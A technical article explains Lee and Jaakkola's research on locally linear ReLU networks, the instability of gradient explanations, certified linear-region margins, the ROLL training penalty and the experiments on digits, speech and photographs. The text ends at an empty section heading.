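# Guang-He Lee and Tommi Jaakkola on locally linear networks and game-theoretic interpretability

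## Why gradient explanations are unstable, and what the authors mean by transparency

A neural network uses thousands or millions of learned numbers to turn an input, such as an image or a series of sensor readings, into a prediction, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from those numbers. Interpretability researchers look for simpler descriptions of what a network does. Many of these descriptions are local, meaning they cover only the network's behaviour near one input. Between 2018 and 2021, Guang-He Lee, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked with Tommi Jaakkola, Lee's advisor, and several colleagues on training networks so that local descriptions of them would be accurate.

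Lee, David Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with a workshop paper, *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (2018), in which they trained a network on time series together with simple local models and penalised disagreement between them. Lee, Jin and colleagues extended the method to molecules in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019). In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola worked on the gradient instead, certifying and then enlarging the region around an input where the gradient stays the same. Lee's thesis, *Building Transparent Models* (2021), sets out the general idea of transparency behind this work.

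### Linear regions and jumping gradients

A gradient explanation scores each input coordinate by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In an image classifier, the coordinates are pixels and the output is a class score, so a large value at a pixel means that a slight change there would change the class score a lot. Practitioners usually draw these values as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. The method relies on the approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ for a small change δ to an input x, where the gradient ∇f(x) contains the coefficients of the linear function that best matches f at x. The formula does not specify how small δ must be for the approximation to be accurate.

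A hidden layer computes z = Wa + b from the previous layer's outputs a, with learned weights W and biases b, and then applies an activation function to each entry of z. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). With ReLU, each hidden neuron is either on, passing z through unchanged, or off, with output zero. The list of these states for a given input is its activation pattern. While the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero, so the whole network computes a single linear function plus a constant. Such a network is called piecewise linear, and the set of inputs that share an activation pattern is a linear region. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality on the input, so the region is a convex polyhedron.

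Inside a linear region the gradient is the same vector at every point. At the border, some neuron's z passes through zero and the neuron switches. The output does not jump, because the neuron contributes nothing on the border anyway, but its share of the slope appears or vanishes all at once. (Two neighbouring regions can happen to have identical coefficients, in which case nothing changes.)

Even a network with two hidden neurons, such as f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), can have unstable gradient explanations. At the input (0.51, 0.50), both neurons are active, the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to x₁. At (0.50, 0.51), the second neuron is inactive. The output is still 0.51, but the gradient is now (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to x₂.

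### How unstable the explanations were

Real networks have far more neurons, so they may have many more borders near any given input. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured how much explanations change when inputs change slightly. If e(x) is the vector of scores that a method gives at x, their measure is the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a small distance ε of x, which is a local version of a Lipschitz constant. For the two points in the example above, the ratio is 100. They set ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst x′ with Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure for functions that are slow to evaluate. They allowed 200 evaluations per point, or 40 for the two slowest methods. A limited search can miss the worst case, so the estimates are, if anything, too low.

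They compared seven methods. Four use gradients or a similar backward pass through the network, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP query the model on altered copies of the input. On a two-dimensional toy problem, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier but erratic ones of a two-layer network. On handwritten digits, random noise that hardly moved the classifier's probability changed the explanations considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion. In another example, a ResNet, a standard image network, gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of the dog and 0.7307 for a perturbed copy that looks the same, yet the two saliency maps are plainly different.

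The mastiff example is close to anecdotal, because the search took too much computation to run on more than a few images of that size. The measure also has no natural threshold for "too unstable", so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods with one another. They found that gradient methods were more stable than methods that query the model on altered inputs.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worked at a larger scale, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a pre-trained network, classified correctly. They computed importance scores in three ways: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference back through the layers). They then changed the images without changing the predicted label. When they randomly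 shifted each pixel up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks, which took up to 300 small steps in the direction that most distorted the scores, distorted them far more. In one correctly classified image, an attack moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

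The 30% figure is probably less serious than it sounds. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise mainly disturbed local pockets of importance and did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate attacks are stronger evidence of instability, because they visibly shifted the maps to other parts of the picture.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility using the second derivative. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a model with a single neuron, S = g(w·x), the perturbation δ = ε·sign(w) changes every importance score by the relative amount ε‖w‖₁·g″/g′, and for weights of fixed overall length ‖w‖₁ can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. This fits their finding that the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to attack than ImageNet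 photographs. But the single-neuron model does not explain the whole effect. Its gradient always points along w, so a perturbation scales all the scores together and never reorders them. Reordering requires several neurons that switch or bend at different places. In a ReLU network H is zero inside each linear region, so the attack had no slope to follow. They therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, and the resulting perturbed images worked on the original network too.

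They also attributed the fragility to the network itself. A saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the perturbation, so a better method of reading gradients will not help much. The remedy has to change the network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model it explains is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any noise the model has picked up. But understanding the phenomenon being modelled requires finding the aspects that the model uses consistently across nearby inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. Training the network to be more stable partly avoids the choice between an exact explanation and a stable one.

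### Stable gradients and stable predictions

Unstable gradient explanations are a different problem from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network predict the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues make this distinction in their paper on locally linear networks. A gradient is stable if it stays approximately the same within a region, whether it is large or small. The function f(x) = 1000x has a perfectly stable gradient, but changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by 10. By contrast, the two-neuron network above outputs the larger of x₁ and x₂ for positive inputs, so moving each coordinate by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01 but can flip the explanation completely.

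Stable outputs and stable gradients are related in practice. Adversarial training aims at stable outputs, but Lee and colleagues expected that it could indirectly help stabilize gradients too. Later work only partly supports this. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarially trained models give sparser saliency maps that are more stable under random noise, though the maps are sometimes brittle.

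The instability has persisted since the studies of 2017 to 2019. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, still describe gradient explanations as often unreliable, and report that penalising curvature directly takes about four times the normal training time. They found that training with a larger learning rate gives some of the same stability with almost no extra computation. The gain often fails to carry over to explanations based on attention weights, which determine which parts of its input a transformer combines. Vision transformers also tend to use smooth activations instead of ReLU, so they have no exact linear regions.

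### Explaining a finished model, or training one to fit its explanation

Most explanation methods take the model as given. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known example, LIME, which explains any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first represents the input as units that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or contiguous patches of an image. It switches off random subsets of these units and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and limiting how many units can have non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation that LIME returns.

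The procedure depends on a simple function matching the model locally, and there may not be one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user. Even a good fit may not explain the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues took two models that predict properties of molecules, one trained for transparency and one trained normally, and fitted a decision tree to each in the same neighbourhood, with the same quality of approximation. The tree for the normally trained model split off a single molecule at each step, so it matched the predictions case by case without revealing a general pattern in how the model behaves there.

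Explanations of the same prediction also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions in the methods that users rarely see, such as what counts as the neighbourhood of an input.

The alternative is to make the explanation part of training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, did this through the architecture. Their model has the form f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) is a short list of features meant to be understandable and θ(x) is a list of coefficients produced by a neural network. A penalty during training forces the coefficients to behave like true local slopes. Lee's methods leave the architecture mostly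 alone and change the training objective, either by rewarding large linear regions or by penalising disagreement with a simple local model, which the 2019 paper calls a witness. In the workshop paper, Lee and colleagues described this as an "intermediate regime" between models that are simple by construction and explanations fitted afterwards. Both approaches require training the model. For a model that already exists, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept, explanation after the fact may be the only option.

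### Transparency as a property one can check

Training of this kind produces what Lee and colleagues call functional transparency, which is narrower than what "interpretability" usually suggests. In each neighbourhood, the predictor behaves approximately like a member of a family of functions chosen beforehand, such as linear functions or shallow decision trees, and one can measure how far it departs from that. Applying the requirement only within neighbourhoods keeps the model powerful, since a network that was linear everywhere would be no better than linear regression. The match is only approximate because a function that was exactly linear in every small neighbourhood would be linear as a whole, since the pieces would have to agree wherever neighbourhoods overlap.

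The paper states that a model with this property is "not necessarily itself human-interpretable". The guarantee covers only how the model behaves. A linear function of ten thousand pixels has the property even if no one can make sense of its coefficients.

Jaakkola presented the idea at an MIT symposium on 20 November 2018, in a talk titled "Interpretability and Functional Transparency". Aleksander Madry, another MIT computer scientist who spoke that day, summarised the approach for MIT News' *3Q* as precisely defining the properties that make a model understandable, then training the model to have them. Madry added that such guarantees involve trade-offs, a theme of all the talks.

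Lee's thesis explains most fully why anyone would want transparency in this sense. Lee contrasts its methods with a "human-centric approach to interpretability" and says that they particularly suit cases that call for factual verification, or where people cannot easily judge an explanation, "e.g., for superhuman models". This reasoning seems sound but limited. People's judgments of whether an explanation looks sensible are of little use once the model detects patterns that they do not, whereas the distance between a network and its best local linear fit can be computed without such judgments. But this check only confirms that the description is accurate. It does not show whether the coefficients reflect good reasons, and for a superhuman model that is likely to be harder to establish than accuracy.

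### The case for judging explanations by their use

Many researchers would reject this starting point. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". The test they rank as most direct has real users do their real task with the explanation, such as doctors making diagnoses. A cheaper test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation. Margins and deviations from a linear fit are formal proxies for quality, which can be measured without people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests based on such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

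Their deeper objection concerns why anyone needs explanations. If a requirement can be written down completely, one can test for it without an explanation. Explanations are useful when the problem is incompletely specified, as when a notion of fairness is too abstract to encode or nobody can list every failure case. On this view, a formally specified property can never be enough, because explanations are meant to catch what the specification left out.

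Some evidence suggests that explanations can do this. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts using LIME could tell which of two classifiers would generalise better. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that a gradient vector may not be interpretable, because nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of contributing features. More recent evidence about explanations in general is less encouraging. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) cites findings that greater transparency does not necessarily help people detect errors, and that explanations can make them rely more on an AI system's advice whether it is right or wrong.

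These findings count against any claim that a stable gradient or a close local fit will by itself improve decisions, though Lee and colleagues do not claim this. Explanations still need to be accurate. A saliency map serves a doctor badly, however clear it looks, if an invisible change to the scan would have made it highlight a different area.

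## How a region of stable gradients is measured and enlarged

The method in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* has two steps. Lee and colleagues first compute how far an input can move before the gradient might change, and then train the network to increase that distance. A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to show both steps by hand:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

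z₃ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 0.5

output = 2·ReLU(z₃)

At the input x = (2, 1), the three neurons have the values 2, 1 and 0.5, so all of them are on, and the output is 1.

### From activation pattern to polyhedron

One can find the polyhedron of inputs that share x's activation pattern by working through the layers in order. Each first-layer neuron's state confines the input to one side of a line (or a hyperplane, with more than two input dimensions). With those states fixed, the second layer's z values are also linear in the input, so each adds another linear constraint. The same argument applies to every later hidden layer.

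In the example, z₁ ≥ 0 means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and z₂ ≥ 0 means x₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2. With both neurons on, z₃ simplifies to 3x₂ − 2.5, so z₃ ≥ 0 means x₂ ≥ 0.833. Together, these constraints give a wedge that starts at the corner (0.667, 0.833) and extends to the right without end. The constraint from z₁ is redundant because every point that satisfies the other two also satisfies it.

The expression 3x₂ − 2.5 holds only while z₁ and z₂ are on. If z₂ switches off, the border of z₃ bends to follow the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such borders "bent hyperplanes" and show that they bend only where they meet the border of a neuron in an earlier layer. Every border is therefore straight inside a single region, so elementary geometry is enough to measure the distance to it.

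### The margin

The margin is the radius of the largest ball around x that stays inside its linear region. Within the region, moving the input by δ changes a neuron's value from z to z + ∇z·δ. The shortest move that brings this value to zero runs along the direction of ∇z and has length |z| / ‖∇z‖. A ball lies inside the polyhedron exactly when it lies on the correct side of every constraint, so the nearest border sets the limit:

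margin = minimum over all hidden neurons of |z| / ‖∇z‖

| Neuron | Value at (2, 1) | Gradient | Length of gradient | Distance to border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| z₂ | 1 | (1, −2) | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| z₃ | 0.5 | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.167 |

The margin is 0.167, so the gradient of the output is (0, 6) at every input closer to (2, 1) than that, and a gradient explanation attributes the prediction entirely to x₂. At (2, 0.8), which is 0.2 away, z₃ equals −0.1, so the neuron is off and the gradient is (0, 0).

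The margin can be calculated exactly for the given activation pattern, without a search, because it depends only on the region that contains x. Finding the smallest change that alters a network's prediction is much harder (NP-complete in general), because the search may have to cross many regions.

In ordinary networks the margin tends to be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, use the same distance formula and prove that, in a randomly initialised network, the average distance to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training. For a network with 1,200 hidden neurons, the size Lee and colleagues used on the same kind of data, that range suggests average margins of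 roughly 0.0003 to 0.001.

### Why the true region can be larger

The margin guarantees a constant gradient inside the ball, but the gradient may stay constant well beyond it, because a neuron can switch without affecting the output. At (0.5, 0.6) in the example network, z₃ is −0.7, so the output is zero whatever the values of z₁ and z₂. The margin there is 0.071, the distance to the border of z₁, but crossing this border leaves the gradient at (0, 0). The nearest point where the gradient changes is the corner at (0.667, 0.833), about four times as far away.

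Lee and colleagues call the whole connected set of inputs that share one gradient a complete linear region. If no data point lies on a border, they can bound the number of these regions that a dataset touches. It is at least the number of distinct gradients among the points and at most the number of distinct activation patterns. When these two counts are equal, they give the exact number of regions.

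How much the margin underestimates the region of stable gradients depends on how often ReLUs switch without changing the gradient. This can happen when ReLUs zero out an entire layer, or when two neighbouring regions happen to have the same coefficients. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights the gradient differs between most regions, so the underestimate is probably small for most inputs.

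### Other distances, and a concurrent discovery

The ℓ1 distance, an alternative to Euclidean distance, adds up the absolute changes to all of an input's coordinates. An ℓ1 ball in D dimensions therefore has 2D corners, each reached by moving one coordinate up or down. If all the corners lie in the linear region, the whole ball does, because the region is convex. Lee and colleagues therefore search along each of the 2D directions. They increase the step until the activation pattern changes, then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest step known to preserve the pattern and the smallest known to change it, until the interval is shorter than 10⁻⁷. Checking the pattern at each step takes only a forward pass. The smallest of the 2D results is the ℓ1 margin.

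From (2, 1), the activation pattern changes when x₂ decreases by 0.167, x₂ increases by 0.5, or x₁ decreases by 1. Increasing x₁ alone never changes it. The ℓ1 margin is the smallest of these steps, 0.167, which equals the Euclidean margin only because the gradient of z₃ points along an axis. The same corner check is impractical for an ℓ∞ ball, which limits the largest change to any coordinate, when D is large, because that ball has 2ᴰ corners.

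Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, independently found a formula that covers all of these distances and makes the search unnecessary. They divide |z| by the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest absolute entry for the ℓ1 distance and the sum of the absolute entries for the ℓ∞ distance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the result as concurrent with their own.

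Croce and colleagues enlarged linear regions to protect against adversarial examples rather than to stabilize explanations. Because a classifier is linear inside each region, they could also compute the distance from an input to the local decision boundary. If that boundary is closer than the edge of the region, the distance to it is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Otherwise, no change smaller than the distance to the edge can alter the prediction. They trained networks to increase both distances. On German traffic signs, they could then compute the exact smallest change for 99.97% of test images with a one-hidden-layer network, against 1.12% after ordinary training. With a convolutional network on the same data, the figure was zero under both kinds of training, so the approach depended heavily on small, simple architectures.

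### From the margin to the ROLL penalty

The obvious way to enlarge margins is to reward them during training. For each training example, Lee and colleagues start from the objective

prediction loss − λ · min |z| / ‖∇z‖

where λ sets how much a large margin counts against accuracy. This is difficult to optimise. The minimum picks out a single neuron per example, and which neuron it picks can change abruptly. The division is worse, because the ratio grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero. Taken literally, the objective favours a useless network: shrinking the first-layer weights towards zero while keeping the biases away from zero gives an unlimited margin and a nearly constant prediction, at a finite cost in prediction loss.

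Lee and colleagues separate the numerator from the denominator by using a symmetry of ReLU networks. If one multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function. Both |z| and ‖∇z‖ scale by that number, so the distance to the border does not change. In the example, doubling z₃ gives it a value of 1, a gradient of (0, 6) and an output weight of 1 instead of 2, while the distance stays at 0.167. As long as no neuron is exactly zero on a training example, one can therefore meet the added requirement that |z| ≥ 1 for every neuron on all the training data by rescaling, without changing the function or the distances.

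With |z| ≥ 1, each distance is at least 1/‖∇z‖, so making the gradients of the hidden neurons small guarantees large margins. Two further changes make the problem smoother. Lee and colleagues minimise ‖∇z‖² instead of maximising its reciprocal, and they replace the strict requirement with a hinge penalty, which is zero when |z| is at least 1 and grows linearly as |z| falls below it. Each neuron then contributes

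‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

where C sets the price of falling short. With C = 1, the three neurons in the example contribute 2, 5 and 9.5. For z₃, this is 9 from the gradient and 0.5 from the hinge.

The expression closely resembles the objective of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the hyperplane farthest from the data. An SVM keeps the weight vector w short and applies a hinge penalty to examples that score less than 1 on their own side. Here ∇z takes the place of w. Inputs have no labels for which side of a neuron's border they belong on, so the penalty uses |z| to allow either side. This matches the transductive SVM, a variant that also learns from unlabelled points.

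Lee and colleagues initially penalised only the neuron with the largest contribution for each example. They compared this version with the raw margin objective on a two-dimensional toy problem, using four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The raw objective enlarged the regions around the training points, while the relaxed one enlarged them across the whole plane and gave a smoother decision boundary. But a single neuron per example is a weak training signal in a large network. The final penalty, called ROLL for "robust local linearity", averages the contributions of the top γ percent of neurons:

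prediction loss + λ · average of [‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)]

With γ = 100, the average covers every hidden neuron, which removes the need to sort them and makes training more stable. In the example, this average is 5.5. Gradients in different layers are strongly correlated, so reducing them in one layer tends to reduce them in others. On handwritten digits, the settings that gave the largest margins used γ = 100.

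These steps make the problem tractable but weaken its link to the margin. A neuron with |z| = 10 and a gradient of length 4 contributes 16, more than z₃ does, although its border is 15 times as far away. The hinge also allows a rescaling that the strict requirement would prevent. Dividing z₃ by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten changes neither the function nor the margin, yet the neuron's contribution falls from 9.5 to 1.04. A larger C penalizes this rescaling more heavily but doesn't rule it out. A low ROLL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee large margins, and they have to be computed again after training.

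Later theory gives the averaging some support. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely region borders are packed around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. They prove that this density is at most a constant times the summed gradient lengths of the hidden neurons. ROLL with γ = 100 penalises the squares of the same lengths, so it also limits the density of borders. But the bound applies only to the average density, so the border nearest a given point could still be close.

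Large regions may also make the data harder to fit, since the network has fewer linear pieces near the data. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) use the same distance formula for the opposite purpose, penalising large values of |z| early in training to bring more borders close to the data. On ImageNet this improved accuracy early in training and left final accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

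### Computing every neuron's gradient

Computing the margin and the ROLL penalty requires the gradient of every hidden neuron with respect to the input. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives, efficiently finds the gradient of only one number at a time, so Lee and colleagues would have had to run it once for each neuron. They instead computed the gradients using the network's linearity within the region.

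They first run x through the network and record its activation pattern. They then build a copy with the same weights and biases, but replace each ReLU with multiplication by one if it was active and zero if it wasn't. The copy is a linear function plus a constant everywhere, and it agrees with the original network inside the region. Its derivative along an axis is therefore the difference between its value one unit along that axis and its value at the origin. Feeding the copy the zero vector and the D unit vectors gives every partial derivative of every neuron. This takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel as a single batch.

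In the example, all three neurons are on, so the copy computes z₃ as z₁ − z₂ − 0.5. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give z₃ the values −2.5, −2.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the first value from the other two gives the gradient (0, 3). The same three passes also give the gradients (1, 1) for z₁ and (1, −2) for z₂. Fixing the pattern is essential because the original network, with its real ReLUs, would give −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5 for z₃, and therefore the wrong gradient, (−1, 1).

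An alternative for fully connected networks is to multiply the layers' weight matrices together with the pattern fixed. This takes a lot of computation for convolutional layers, because it requires writing each convolution as a huge matrix.

A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 input coordinates, and that many copies do not fit in a graphics processor's memory. The sum of all squared gradient lengths can be split into one contribution per input axis, which is the sum of the squared partial derivatives along that axis. For such large inputs, Lee and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty by drawing a few axes at random, averaging their contributions and multiplying by D. In the example, the x₁ axis contributes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the x₂ axis 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, for a total of 16. Drawing one axis and doubling its contribution gives either 4 or 28. The estimate is right on average, but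 a small sample can be far off. The hinge term needs no sampling, because one ordinary forward pass gives every |z|.

Sampling works only when γ = 100, because a lower γ means choosing the worst neurons, which requires their full gradients. Sampling cannot certify a margin for the same reason, so Lee and colleagues could train on larger inputs than they could certify margins for.

They timed a complete training step for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, which have 784 input coordinates:

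| Training method | Time per step (10⁻⁵ seconds) | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 129 | 1 |
| Full ROLL, back-propagation | 31,185 | 242 |
| Full ROLL, forward passes | 2,667 | 21 |
| ROLL with three sampled axes | 298 | 2.3 |

The forward-pass method is about 12 times as fast as back-propagation, a much smaller speedup than an idealised count of operations suggests. If parallel computation added no time, a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons would need 8 operations with forward passes and 6,000 with back-propagation. Sampling gives a further ninefold speedup, and Lee and colleagues report accuracy and margins comparable to those of the full penalty. They call the remaining overhead minimal, which seems generous for a method that more than doubles training time, but the increase is manageable.

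### Which networks the method covers

The method applies to any network built from affine maps and ReLU-like activations, including convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, is also piecewise linear but harder to handle. Its activation pattern has to specify which value is largest, so a unit that chooses among N values adds N − 1 constraints, one for each value that could become the largest instead. The region is still a convex polyhedron, but it has more borders. Lee and colleagues sketch this extension but recommend replacing max-pooling with average-pooling or convolutions with larger strides, which add no constraints. They replaced the max-pooling layer in their own image network for this reason.

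Networks with smooth activations have no linear regions to measure, which is a more serious limit. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern architectures. The margin is therefore undefined for many current models, although it is still defined for ReLU networks such as ResNet101.

Later methods avoid the problem by allowing the gradient to change a little. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute upper and lower limits for each entry of the gradient over a box of inputs around x. They do this by passing intervals instead of single numbers through the network, forwards and then backwards, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The limits are valid but loose, so the method can fail to certify an explanation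 that is in fact stable. It can certify a box that contains many region borders if the gradient changes little across them, whereas the margin stops at the nearest border even if the gradient barely changes there. The basic version assumes that activation functions never decrease, which is not true of GELU and SiLU because both dip slightly for negative inputs.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use a related idea to stop models from relying on irrelevant features, such as hospital tags in chest X-rays. They penalise the largest gradient on those features anywhere in a ball around each training example. Finding this maximum is intractable, so they approximate it by random sampling, gradient-based search or computing an upper bound. Only the upper bound gives a guarantee, because sampling and search can miss the worst point in the ball. They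 scaled the training to ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

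## What the experiments on stable gradients show

Lee and colleagues tested ROLL on handwritten digits, speech and photographs, comparing it with a network trained the same way but without the penalty. They computed exact margins for the digits and speech. The photographs had too many pixels for that, so they searched for small changes to each image that distorted its gradient.

### Handwritten digits

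The digits come from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images. Lee and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons on 55,000 images, tuned it on 5,000 and tested it on 10,000. They tried a grid of ROLL settings and kept the network with the largest median margin at each of two accuracy levels on the tuning images, one equal to that of ordinary training and the other one percentage point lower.

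| Training | Test accuracy | Median margin | Largest margin | Complete linear regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, equal accuracy | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, lower accuracy | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median margin grows about 15-fold at equal accuracy and about 50-fold when accuracy drops by one percentage point. Lee and colleagues claim only 10-fold and 30-fold gains, which match the growth in their median ℓ1 margins.

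But the margins are still tiny. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level out of 255 is about 0.0039. Under ordinary training, changing a single pixel by one grey level moves the image about six times as far as the median margin. The median margin is large enough for a one-level change in five pixels with the 98% ROLL network, and in 57 pixels with the 97% network. Changing all 784 pixels by one level moves the image by 0.11, well beyond both medians. Ghorbani and colleagues disturbed saliency maps by shifting every pixel by 8 levels, which would move an MNIST image by about 0.88. That is twice the largest margin of any test image, so ROLL does not certify any of them against noise of that size.

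This comparison is somewhat harsh on ROLL, because the margin measures the distance to a border only in the worst direction. Random noise can usually travel further before it reaches a border, and crossing the border may barely change the gradient. Sattelberg's doctoral thesis, *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), gives some evidence of how crowded and redundant the regions are. On a small part of a plane through three similar images of handwritten zeros, networks with only 128 hidden neurons had hundreds or thousands of regions. Fewer than 1% of MNIST training images shared a region with another. Yet in a toy problem of separating a circle from the ring around it, the coefficients of 93 regions fell into ten clusters. Sattelberg also found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had more regions but smoother-looking coefficients than those trained with AdamW.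 The distance to the nearest border is therefore an imperfect guide to how much an explanation will change.

### Speech

The second experiment used the Japanese Vowel dataset, where the task is to identify which of nine speakers produced a recording. Each recording has 7 to 29 time steps, with 12 measurements at each step. Lee and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order, with 512 hidden neurons. ROLL raised the median margin from 0.000061 to 0.000207 (about 3.4 times) at 98% accuracy, and to 0.001249 (about 20 times) at 97%. These margins are not comparable with those for MNIST because the measurements are on a different scale from pixels.

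They also used the search behind the ℓ1 margin to find how far each measurement could move up or down on its own. In the two recordings they plotted, these ranges were consistently wider with ROLL. The ranges are perhaps a more useful certificate than a single radius because they show which moments in a recording have the least stable gradients.

The dataset has no separate tuning set, so Lee and colleagues chose among 130 settings by their results on the test set and warn readers to treat the results as validation figures. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a 20-fold gain in margin. The accuracies are less certain, since the chosen setting may have matched the accuracy of ordinary training on these recordings partly by luck.

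### Photographs

The third experiment came closest to the networks people used in practice. Lee and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. They estimated the ROLL penalty from 360 of the 268,203 input axes. Accuracy was 80.8% with ROLL and 80.7% without it.

They measured distortion instead of margins. Distortion is the sum of the absolute differences between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at an altered copy, where both gradients are of the correct class's score and each pixel value could change by up to 8/256. For each of 1,024 test images, they averaged the distortion over 8,000 random alterations and separately searched for the alteration that distorted the gradient most.

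| Gradient distortion | Ordinary training | ROLL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random alterations, median image | 777.4 | 732.0 | 6% |
| Average over random alterations, worst image | 3,666.7 | 2,652.2 | 28% |
| Largest found by search, median image | 1,118.2 | 1,046.7 | 6% |
| Largest found by search, worst image | 5,473.5 | 3,882.8 | 29% |

The improvement is small for a typical photograph. The larger reduction, 29%, comes from a single photograph of a rainbow, the worst case for both networks.

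The search also gives only a lower bound on the worst distortion. Lee and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that started from 4,800 randomly altered copies of an image, kept the quarter with the most distorted gradients, replaced the rest with random mixtures of pairs from that quarter, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Apart from clipping to the allowed range, every candidate was a mixture of the starting copies, so the search covered only a small part of a 268,203-dimensional space. For the median image, the worst distortion it found was only about 1.4 times the average distortion from random alterations. A stronger search, such as the one Ghorbani and colleagues ran on a smoothed copy of the network, might have found much larger distortions in both networks.

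Another problem with the measure is that absolute distortion can fall simply because gradients shrink. This is an inference from the measure's definition, not a reported finding. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.94 would reduce every distortion by 6% without changing any predicted class or normalised saliency map. ROLL penalises the gradients of hidden neurons, so some shrinkage is plausible. Dividing each distortion by the size of the original gradient would have helped to distinguish more stable gradients from smaller ones.

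Of the 1,024 images the search produced for each network, only 40 changed the predicted label with ROLL and 42 with ordinary training. Most of the distorted explanations were therefore for predictions that had not changed, which supports treating gradient stability as a separate problem from adversarial examples. The similar counts are little evidence of whether ROLL protects predictions, because the search was not designed to change them.

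### Penalising curvature instead of borders

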